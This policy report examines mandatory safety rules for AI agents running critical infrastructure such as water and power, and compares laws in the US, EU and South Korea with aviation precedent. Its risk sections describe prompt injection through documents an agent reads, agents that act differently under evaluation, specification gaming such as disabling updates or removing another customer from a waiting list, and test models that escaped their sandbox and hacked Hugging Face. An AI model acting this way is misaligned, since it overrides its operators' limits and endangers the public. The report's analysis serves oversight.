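# Mandatory minimum safety requirements for autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure

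## AI agents in the control of critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security, such as power, water and transport. Computers have run much of the equipment in these systems for decades. Engineers call the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office IT that handles email and invoices. A fault in OT can have physical effects, such as opening the wrong valve, whereas a fault in office IT usually results in lost data or money.

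Infrastructure operators, the companies and public bodies that run these systems, have begun to hand some of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Operators do this mostly under voluntary guidance. Whether the law should set a mandatory minimum, a legally enforceable standard that every covered party must meet, depends heavily on what the agents can affect and how they fail. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares the present to the 1990s, when utilities started connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle to contain.

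### From the sensor to the office

Engineers usually describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels 0 to 5 by its distance from the physical process. At a water utility that disinfects its supply with chlorine, for example, level 0 includes a sensor in the pipe that measures the chlorine and a pump that injects more. At level 1, a controller (a small, rugged computer) reads the sensor and adjusts the pump to hold the chlorine at a target value, called the set point, such as 0.8 milligrams per litre. Level 2 is the control room, where staff watch the readings on screens and can change the set point. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes maintenance support systems and the historian, a database that stores years of readings. Levels 4 and 5 hold the business network, which includes billing, planning, email and the connection to the outside world.

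Systems at lower levels have more direct physical effects, while those at higher levels are more exposed to outsiders. Anyone can send a message to the billing department, for example, but nobody outside the utility can send one to the chlorine sensor. An agent that reads email at level 4 and writes set points at level 2 therefore connects the most exposed part of the utility to one of the most consequential.

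For now, predictive models and large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, are typically used at different levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, places predictive models at levels 0 to 3, where they flag failing equipment or forecast maintenance. It places LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data from the operational technology (OT) network.

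### Control loops, predictive models and agents

The controller at level 1 normally runs a fixed control loop. The commonest kind, the PID loop, calculates its output *u* from the error *e*, the gap between the set point and the reading:

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* + *K*d d*e*(*t*)/d*t*

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer picks the three constants. The same history of readings always produces the same output, so the engineer can work out in advance what the loop will do at its limits.

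Fixed control loops work poorly for slow and changeable processes. At one water agency, a Rockwell Automation customer, a PID loop opened and closed the air valves on wastewater tanks as the oxygen level changed. The tanks were so large that conditions had changed by the time each adjustment took effect, and staff usually had to intervene every day.

A trained predictive model does better here because it learns from past data how the process behaves. It might forecast tomorrow's chlorine demand from flow, temperature and season. The model can fail in conditions absent from its training data, so it lacks the exact guarantees of the fixed loop. But because it still takes a known list of numbers and returns a number, engineers can replay ten years of records through it, count the errors, and clamp the output to a safe range.

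*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners, describes an LLM-based agent as an LLM joined to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows to pursue goals that the user may have only partly specified. A manager at a water utility could type "keep chlorine within limits this weekend and use less of it". The agent might then read the weather forecast, query the plant's log of past readings, check a contractor's maintenance report and write a new set point.

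That instruction leaves out most of what a tester needs to know, such as how close to the lower limit the chlorine may go and whether the agent may also change the pumping schedule. Nobody has specified the correct output, so the tester can't compare the agent's output against it as they would with a fixed control loop.

An LLM can also give different replies to the same request because developers usually build in some randomness, as CISA and its partners note. An engineer can reduce this randomness, but that only makes responses to identical inputs more consistent, and a working plant rarely produces the same input twice.

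Tools make the problem worse because errors compound over a chain of actions. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, it has about an 82 per cent chance of getting them all right (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The text a tool returns can also steer the agent's next step.

An LLM receives both its instructions and its data as text, so a sentence in a contractor's report can act as a command. Security specialists call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. A PID loop is not vulnerable to it because it receives only numbers within a sensor's range. Tests of an agent that reads email therefore have to account for whatever a stranger might write. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which makes even a good test result less reliable.

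This looseness also makes agents attractive. An agent that can read a fault report, a staff roster and a weather warning together could help in situations that no control loop was tuned for, such as a burst water main on a short-staffed Sunday.

### What runs today

Deployed systems differ mainly in who carries out the action. Some give advice, and a person decides and acts. Under supervised action, the software prepares the step but must have a person's agreement before carrying it out, a rule known as prior approval. Under autonomous control, the software acts by itself while people watch and can step in.

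Most of the AI that operators use today gives advice. Latitude Media found that most AI tools in the energy sector have been used for forecasting, such as predicting load or prices. New York's utilities use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The state's regulators nonetheless see new risks to critical infrastructure in this growing use, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). Water plants across the United States use predictive models to inform staff, who still run the plants themselves, according to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*. In Pinghu, a city in eastern China, a model named Qihang assists local grid dispatchers. China Daily (2025) reported that the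 model cut the time they spend retrieving information by 30 per cent.

LLM agents also advise grid operators. The California Independent System Operator, which oversees reliability for much of the western US grid, receives more than 700 new requests a day to take power plants or lines out of service. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes agents now in use there. One analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes, another answers questions about procedures with citations, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro, who works for the vendor, OATI, reports the agents' speed but not how often they miss a problem, which matters more to reviewers who start the morning from the agents' report.

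Supervised action is less well documented than advice. A guest column in Water Online (2026) describes a design in which an agent gathers data on a suspected fault and sends the distribution manager a notice to review and approve. The column cites a working precursor at the Swedish utility VA SYD, but that system is still advisory and ranks suspected leaks by probability and impact.

Autonomous control predates the current interest in AI agents. The best-documented case is Google's data centres, where an AI system that first gave advice was later given control. Google (2016) reported that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy it used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Data-centre staff vetted the system's recommendations and carried them out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that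 the staff found this took too much effort and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly.

Every five minutes the new system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picked the best combination that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions it had low confidence in. The local control system then checked the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out. Staff could leave AI mode at any time, and the older rule-based automation would take over. Energy savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao say that the team deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than necessary, giving up some savings for safety.

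In early 2022, the Japanese synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials let a reinforcement-learning system run a distillation column for 35 days. Such systems learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Existing control methods had not managed the job, and experienced staff had been setting the valves themselves. The company adopted the system permanently in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the system, reported that the column used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control, though any automation that works would look good by that comparison. The system operates only two valves (Yokogawa, *"A world's first" is now routine*).

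One water agency replaced its fixed control loop with an AI application on a plant controller, at level 1 of the Purdue model. Rockwell Automation says the application reduces airflow by up to 31 per cent and saves more than $100,000 a year, without needing staff to intervene. Chemical dosing is among the main targets for a new reinforcement-learning product for water plants, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*.

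On 12 June 2026, solar output in Xinchang County, eastern China, surged with the heat, and power began to flow backwards through the local grid. A dispatch agent belonging to State Grid Zhejiang ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five lines were operating, and the reverse flow ended. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) attributes a year-on-year rise of about 32 per cent in local use of renewable energy to the pilot, but that comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from that of the weather or new equipment. The system, which relies on reinforcement learning, is the clearest of these cases of an AI agent acting on a public grid.

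The systems that act directly on equipment are narrow, with a known set of readings and controls, while the LLM agents mostly advise. This division is current practice, but nothing technical enforces it, and an LLM agent could write a set point through the same interface that a reinforcement-learning system uses. Xinhua (2026) describes a Chinese product that comes close to this. A plant manager types a request in ordinary language, and within seconds an AI agent produces a complete schedule for charging the site's batteries. Google's experience suggests that pressure will build to drop human approval, since people who approve good recommendations all day will eventually ask why they have to. Record-keeping is inadequate even for present uses. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026), Wilden reports an expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct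 what an AI system had read and done, or why.

### How an agent can cause harm

The most obvious danger is that an agent will make mistakes. If the water utility switches to a reservoir whose water uses up chlorine faster, a model trained on the old supply will keep adding too little, and its output will show no sign of a problem. CISA and its partners call this gradual loss of accuracy model drift. LLMs also make other kinds of errors. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, told the panel described by Khuhro that LLMs make up categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. Staff who rely on the software may not notice the problems it misses, and they may also be out of practice at running the plant by hand.

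An agent can also cause harm by meeting its goal as written in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. At the water utility, an agent told to reduce chlorine alarms could do so by widening the alarm limits. In a low-stakes real case that came to light in August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia, asked to book gym classes, altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. Many actions in a water or power system are just as hard to reverse.

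An attacker can try to hijack an agent by giving it text to read, because the agent treats text as possible instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider had no authority to order that. Similarly, an attacker could try to change chlorine set points by sending a report or email to an agent with access to them, without breaking into the controller.

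Any of these failures can spread. Agents may trust and act on another agent's false output, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a single error can bring down a whole system of linked agents. Failures can also spread through the physical links between utilities and data centres. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI runs in data centres that need electricity and water. A power company's agent that cuts supply to the wrong district could stop the water pumps there, and a data centre that loses its cooling water could take other agents offline. Protection systems, which shut a process down automatically when it crosses a limit, would stop some of these chains, but each monitors only the equipment it protects, not conditions at neighbouring utilities.

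### The July 2026 incident

Few of these failures have been publicly documented in infrastructure so far. The most serious public case of agents exceeding their limits comes from software testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a test environment with restricted internet access. The models reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to complete the test (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

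Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the breach to models using misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models.

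Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests, after being given internet access by mistake. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI promised stricter requirements during development and more isolated test environments. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a monitor that blocks anything resembling an escape attempt. It also reports that calls for regulation grew, and that by September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying the company would welcome safety requirements for the leading laboratories.

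None of these systems controlled infrastructure. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judges that the immediate consequences were limited but argues that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. This is conjecture, and the comparison is loose because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model, very different from a controller that operates two valves. The finding that does apply to a utility is that an enclosure built for these models by specialists failed to contain them.

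The candidates for a mandatory minimum are human override, audit logs and isolation. Human override lets an authorised person stop, block or replace an agent's action and return control to other means. An audit log records what an agent received, decided and did, and the agent cannot alter it. Isolation limits what an agent can reach and change, and these limits are enforced outside the agent.

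## Voluntary guidance and binding law today

Government agencies have published detailed advice on AI agents in critical infrastructure, but legislatures have turned little of it into law. The binding measures tend to require little or to apply to someone other than the infrastructure operator.

### From advice to statute

A safety practice can become binding by degrees. Suppose engineers agree that control-room staff should be able to disconnect an agent from the equipment. At a water utility, that agreement could take any of six forms, which the table lists from least to most binding.

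| Step | How the practice reaches the utility | What the utility risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A government agency recommends it | No penalty |
| Consensus standard | A standards body writes it into a document that auditors can check against | Loss of a certificate |
| Contract or insurance term | A customer or insurer makes it a condition of the deal | Damages or a refused claim |
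| Standard adopted into law | A regulator orders utilities to follow the standard | Fines |
| Licence condition | A regulator writes it into the utility's permit to operate | Fines or loss of the permit |
| Statute | A legislature imposes the duty itself | Whatever penalty the statute sets |

Guidance can matter even when there is no penalty for ignoring it. After an accident, a court deciding whether a utility took reasonable care may look at what government agencies had advised.

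Companies, engineers and officials negotiate consensus standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards are voluntary but precise enough to audit against, so buyers, insurers and regulators often adopt them instead of writing their own. For example, an industry body drafts the cybersecurity standards for the US power grid, and a federal regulator makes them mandatory.

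Contracts and insurance can be put in place faster than regulations, but they protect only the people who sign them. A small water utility may have to accept whatever terms its software vendor offers, and the households that drink the water take no part in the negotiation.

How binding a rule is does not indicate how demanding it is. Agencies can ask for a great deal in guidance because nobody has to comply, while a statute may require no more than a document.

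### Three ways to write one rule

How much a rule demands depends largely on its form. A prescriptive rule names the measure to take. For the disconnection requirement, it might read: "The utility shall fit a hard-wired switch in the control room that cuts every connection between the agent and the plant's controllers." An inspector can check compliance in minutes. But the switch does not ensure that the plant can run without the agent, and the wording may not suit next year's equipment.

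A performance-based rule specifies a result but not how to achieve it, for example: "Control-room staff shall be able to end the agent's control of any pump or valve within 10 seconds, and the plant shall then keep chlorine within legal limits for 24 hours." This rule covers both ending the agent's control and operating safely afterward. Checking compliance requires a realistic test, and someone has to choose the numbers. Ten seconds is probably stricter than necessary for chlorine in a large tank and far too slow for some electrical faults.

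A management-based rule requires the company to plan: "The utility shall assess how staff could lose control of the agent, write a procedure for disconnecting it, rehearse the procedure every year and send the results to the regulator." This suits a regulator who knows less about the plant than the utility does. But a utility can comply with a poor plan, especially if nobody outside the company reads it.

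Legislators often mix these forms, and a small edit can replace one with another. That happened in Montana.

### What the agencies advise

The two most important guidance documents are the December 2025 principles on AI in OT, from CISA and its foreign partners, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The December principles are for companies that own and run OT equipment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers LLM-based agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for governance in OT. An operator whose agent reads email on the business network and writes set points in the control room needs both documents.

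The central advice in the May guidance is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out an LLM agent that sets chlorine doses, no matter what safeguards are in place.

The agencies are not entirely consistent about limiting agents to low-risk tasks. They first note that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. Later they recommend human approval before high-impact actions, and both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. Organisations that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for that advice. The agencies presumably expect some organisations to go further than they recommend, and want them to take precautions.

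They also leave each organisation to sort its agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A utility under pressure to cut costs therefore decides for itself what counts as low-risk.

The agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", but they cannot enforce them through this guidance. A disclaimer at the end describes the material as general and excludes liability for any loss from relying on it.

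A legislature could not simply copy the document into law. Much of its advice is for organisations to consider a measure, or to take it where possible, and an inspector cannot enforce that. The agencies also warn that the relevant standards are immature and that many tests of agents give different results after small changes in wording. Because regulators can hardly require utilities to pass tests that do not yet work reliably, there is a reason to begin with duties that an inspector can check without them, such as being able to disconnect the agent.

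### Montana's missing shutdown duty

Montana's legislature considered that duty in 2025 and dropped it. The bill, SB 212, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), mostly limits government. It treats owning and using computers as part of the rights to property and free expression, and lets state and local government restrict that use only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

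Critical infrastructure had its own section. In the first text, anyone who deployed an AI system that controlled a facility, in whole or in part, had to be able to disable the system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". This rule is performance-based but vague. The deployer also had to keep a risk management policy, with a fallback for running the facility without the AI, and review and test it every year.

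The version that the Montana Legislature enacted requires the deployer only to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. It drops the shutdown duty, the fallback, the annual review and the test. The deployer must write the policy "after deploying the system", but the Act sets no deadline for writing it and no penalty for failing to do so. The duty is now section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), under which a plan prepared for federal requirements also counts as compliance. One of the frameworks listed in the section, "ISO/IEC 4200", appears to be a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for managing AI.

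The enacted duty also covers fewer systems. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define. It excludes AI for narrow procedural tasks and technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language under an acceptable-use policy. An LLM that advises grid dispatchers probably falls outside the duty. The vendor of a dosing agent could argue that adjusting a pump is a narrow procedural task.

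Another edit could matter more in the long run. The first text listed ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control as an example of a compelling government interest. The enacted text replaces this example with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, but a Montana agency or county that wanted to require a disconnect would now have to show a compelling interest without relying on that example.

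Neither version includes a reason for the change. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that AI regulation had slowed across the states because of a change of policy in Washington and fear of foreign competition after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek. This makes a lighter duty unsurprising, but it does not show why Montana's legislators made this change.

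### California's approval bill

California's SB 833 would have required prior approval, which goes further than a disconnect. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) collects the bill's versions and votes. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a statement of intent. The version the Senate passed 37–0 that June would have required a state agency in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor its AI in real time and approve any plan or action before the AI carried it out. In *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, McNerney's office described the bill as potentially the first such law in the nation.

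The Assembly then amended the bill on 7 July to add a duty to report AI failures. The duty applied beyond state agencies, to any entity whose conduct could materially affect infrastructure. Reporting deadlines ranged from four hours, for a continuing threat to public safety, to 14 days. The penalty for not reporting was at most $500 for every seven days.

Industry groups led by TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the reports would put confidential information at risk and that it was unclear who had to file them. McNerney removed the reporting duty ten days after adding it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) attributes the removal to concerns about the duty and possible conflicts with related bills. The change also removed the bill's only penalty and apparently resolved the industry's main objection.

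The final version also weakened the requirement for prior approval. The Senate's version had exempted only existing systems that a pause for approval would destabilise. The final version let an agency switch to periodic review whenever its designated staff judged prior approval "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation. The committee defended this as flexibility, and some exception was necessary because people cannot sensibly approve every action of a fast controller. But prior approval disrupts almost any system built to act by itself, so the duty would have applied most firmly to systems that already waited for people. Google's cooling software, which chose new actions every five minutes, would easily have qualified for the exception.

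The bill was also narrow, applying only to state agencies. It would have covered the Department of Water Resources, which runs California's largest water-delivery system, but not a private power company or a city's water department. The committee's examples of AI in infrastructure included the California Independent System Operator, where LLM agents now review power-outage requests. Even that organisation may have fallen outside the bill, because it is a nonprofit corporation.

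On 13 August 2026, the Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill. The two-year session has since ended, so any new bill would have to start again. The official history gives no reason, but the committee's earlier analysis focused on cost. The committee estimated that compliance might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that, including six full-time positions. The state's forestry and fire department reported that it already had people oversee its AI tools but could not say what this cost.

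According to the privacy committee's analysis, California's technology department asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and none of the 198 that replied reported any. The survey defined high risk by effects on individuals, such as access to housing or credit, so an agency could truthfully leave out a system that runs pumps. The committee still found the answer hard to reconcile with the broad use of AI in the agencies that manage infrastructure. If a similar law lets each agency decide whether it has a covered system, agencies may report very few.

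### Federal bills aimed at developers

In Congress, the most prominent proposal puts the duty on the companies that make AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company only if it offers such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A water utility that buys access to a model meets neither condition.

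Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the model down entirely. They would have 15 days to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions.

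None of this gives control-room staff a way to disconnect an agent. A shutdown could disrupt plant operations, because it would disable every agent that relied on the model, at every utility, at about the same time. The bill requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and a company under an order would have to warn users where practicable. The department would also have to consider moving dependent operations to backup systems, but no utility would have to own one.

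The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to incidents including the July breach at Hugging Face, but the bill's definitions make it doubtful that this breach would be covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test. The bill also covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as happening in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI had lost control of this one, but that would not resolve the objection that the model was unreleased.

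*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants mandatory monitoring instead of a kill switch, because he thinks AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. The July breach partly supports this view, since Hugging Face contained it without any new federal power.

As of late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If that fails, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. President Trump has threatened to veto that Congress's bills.

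Two other proposals deal more directly with agents or with human shutdown. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and runs them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Infrastructure operators could use these standards directly, but would be bound by them only if a regulator or another law adopted them. The AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to design their systems so that people could shut them down in an emergency. The Senate blocked it in September.

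### The executive order and the states

President Trump's main order on AI and cybersecurity avoids new duties for infrastructure operators. The preamble to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, rejects "overly burdensome regulation". *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, a law-firm summary by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), describes a voluntary framework under which developers engage with the government before releasing advanced models. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, adds that the order rules out new mandatory licensing of models.

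The order instead offers infrastructure operators help, setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and widening access to defensive tools.

Scott Orton predicts in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* that voluntary cooperation will soon become compulsory. He emphasises the binding operational directives that CISA must issue, which he reads as part of a plan to harden infrastructure. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the directives as covering civilian federal systems, and the passage Orton quotes is about giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to tools. Orton also runs a company that sells cybersecurity products to infrastructure operators. His prediction may prove right, but the order as it stands places no new duty on a private water utility.

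That leaves the states to set binding rules, unless Congress stops them. Pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, has been in dispute since at least December 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would reverse much of this by keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and overriding only the weaker ones. By late November, nobody had published bill text based on that outline.

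The executive branch has also tried to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested each federal attempt since December 2025, arguing that only Congress can limit these laws. Lieu's office took the same position.

The FRONTIER Act's wording concerns developers, so a state law requiring a water utility to keep a working disconnect would seem to survive it. A requirement that the agent's vendor report failures might not, if the vendor counts as a developer. States that want to act now face less legal risk if they regulate the infrastructure operator.

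### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further than any of the American measures. It treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

It can be hard to decide whether an agent is a safety component. The Act's definition includes a component whose failure would endanger people or property, and an agent that sets chlorine doses seems to fit. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages that guide interpretation, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A vendor could therefore argue that a dosing agent is not a safety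 component because it runs the process rather than protecting it. This would be a perverse result, because an agent that runs the process can do more damage than one that monitors it.

The Act also has exemptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, and Montana's list of exclusions closely resembles them.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life and build in automatic logging and human oversight. Companies that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

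The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes infrastructure. The later date takes effect only through an amending regulation published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

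Under the 2024 text, high-risk systems already on the market at the start date are exempt from most of these duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2030. A private utility that installs an agent early could therefore remain exempt for years. The length of the exemption would depend on whether regulators count a new underlying model as a significant change, because vendors replace these models often.

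South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems used in energy supply and drinking-water production, and requires risk management, human supervision and documentation. These duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

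The table sets out these instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Step on the scale | Who must act | Form | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT principles, December 2025 | Guidance | Infrastructure operators | Advice | Published | None |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 | Guidance | Developers, vendors and users of agents | Advice | Published | None |
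| Montana SB 212 | Statute | Deployers of AI that controls facilities | Management-based | In force | None in the Act |
| California SB 833 | Proposed statute | State agencies | Prescriptive, with annual assessments | Held in committee, August 2026 | None in the final version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed statute | Largest model developers | Mainly performance-based | In House committee | $2 million a day; $20 million under emergency orders |
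| Executive Order 14409 | Order to federal agencies | Federal agencies | Mixed | In force | None for infrastructure operators |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Statute | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Mixed | From 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text; 2 December 2027 under the agreed amendment | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | AI businesses | Mainly management-based | In force | 30 million won |

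### Rules that cover agents as ordinary software

Many rules that predate AI agents apply to a utility whatever software it runs. In the United States, federal drinking-water rules cap chlorine at an annual average of 4 milligrams per litre. Plants that treat surface water must also not let the disinfectant level in water entering the pipes fall below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. A utility that breaks these limits is responsible whether an employee, a fixed control loop or an LLM agent chose the dose.

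Other rules deal with the computers themselves. Under a 2018 federal law, US water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their automated systems and prepare emergency plans. An agent with access to the controls belongs in that assessment. The mandatory standards for the North American high-voltage grid require power companies to control access to important computer systems, record security events and manage software changes. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards do not cover most local distribution networks.

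The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires larger energy, water and transport companies to manage risks to their networks. China's rules on power monitoring systems, which took effect in January 2025, require grid companies to separate control networks from office networks. That separation applies to State Grid Zhejiang's dispatch agent as it does to any other program.

These rules fit agents imperfectly. Security rules mostly govern whether a program or person has permission to reach the equipment. An agent with valid credentials may comply with every access rule and still do harm, for example by misreading a maintenance report and writing a bad set point. The chlorine limits cover that error, but only once the chlorine level is already outside them. If a process takes hours to become dangerous, staff may have time to notice and correct the error. A power grid can fail in seconds, so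 a limit on the outcome does little there unless something else stops the agent first.

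## How aviation made rules for automated systems binding

An aircraft can go from normal flight to disaster in seconds, so aviation regulators set requirements in advance instead of relying mainly on penalties afterward. They specify what equipment an aircraft must carry and limit how its automatic systems can fail, and an airline may not carry passengers until it and the manufacturer have shown that they comply. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces these rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

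Most of the safeguards below went through a period of trials or voluntary use before they became compulsory.

| Safeguard | Before the lasting rule | Trigger | Lasting rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Two withdrawn mandates, then airline tests | A dependable recorder came on sale | August 1957 | July 1958 |
| Cockpit voice recorder | FAA feasibility study, 1960 | Accident investigators' recommendation | June 1964 | July 1966, moved to September 1966 for jets and turboprops |
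| Ground proximity warning | Some airlines fitted it early | A series of crashes, then TWA 514 in December 1974 | December 1974 | December 1975, with extensions to June 1976 |
| Collision avoidance | Airline trials from 1981 | Cerritos collision, August 1986 | January 1989 | December 1991, moved to December 1993 |
| Safety management system | FAA pilot project from 2007 | Colgan Air crash, February 2009 | January 2015 | 2018 |

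### Flight recorders

A flight data recorder, aviation's nearest equivalent to an audit log, stores readings such as altitude and airspeed in a case built to survive a crash. US regulators needed three attempts to make recorders mandatory.

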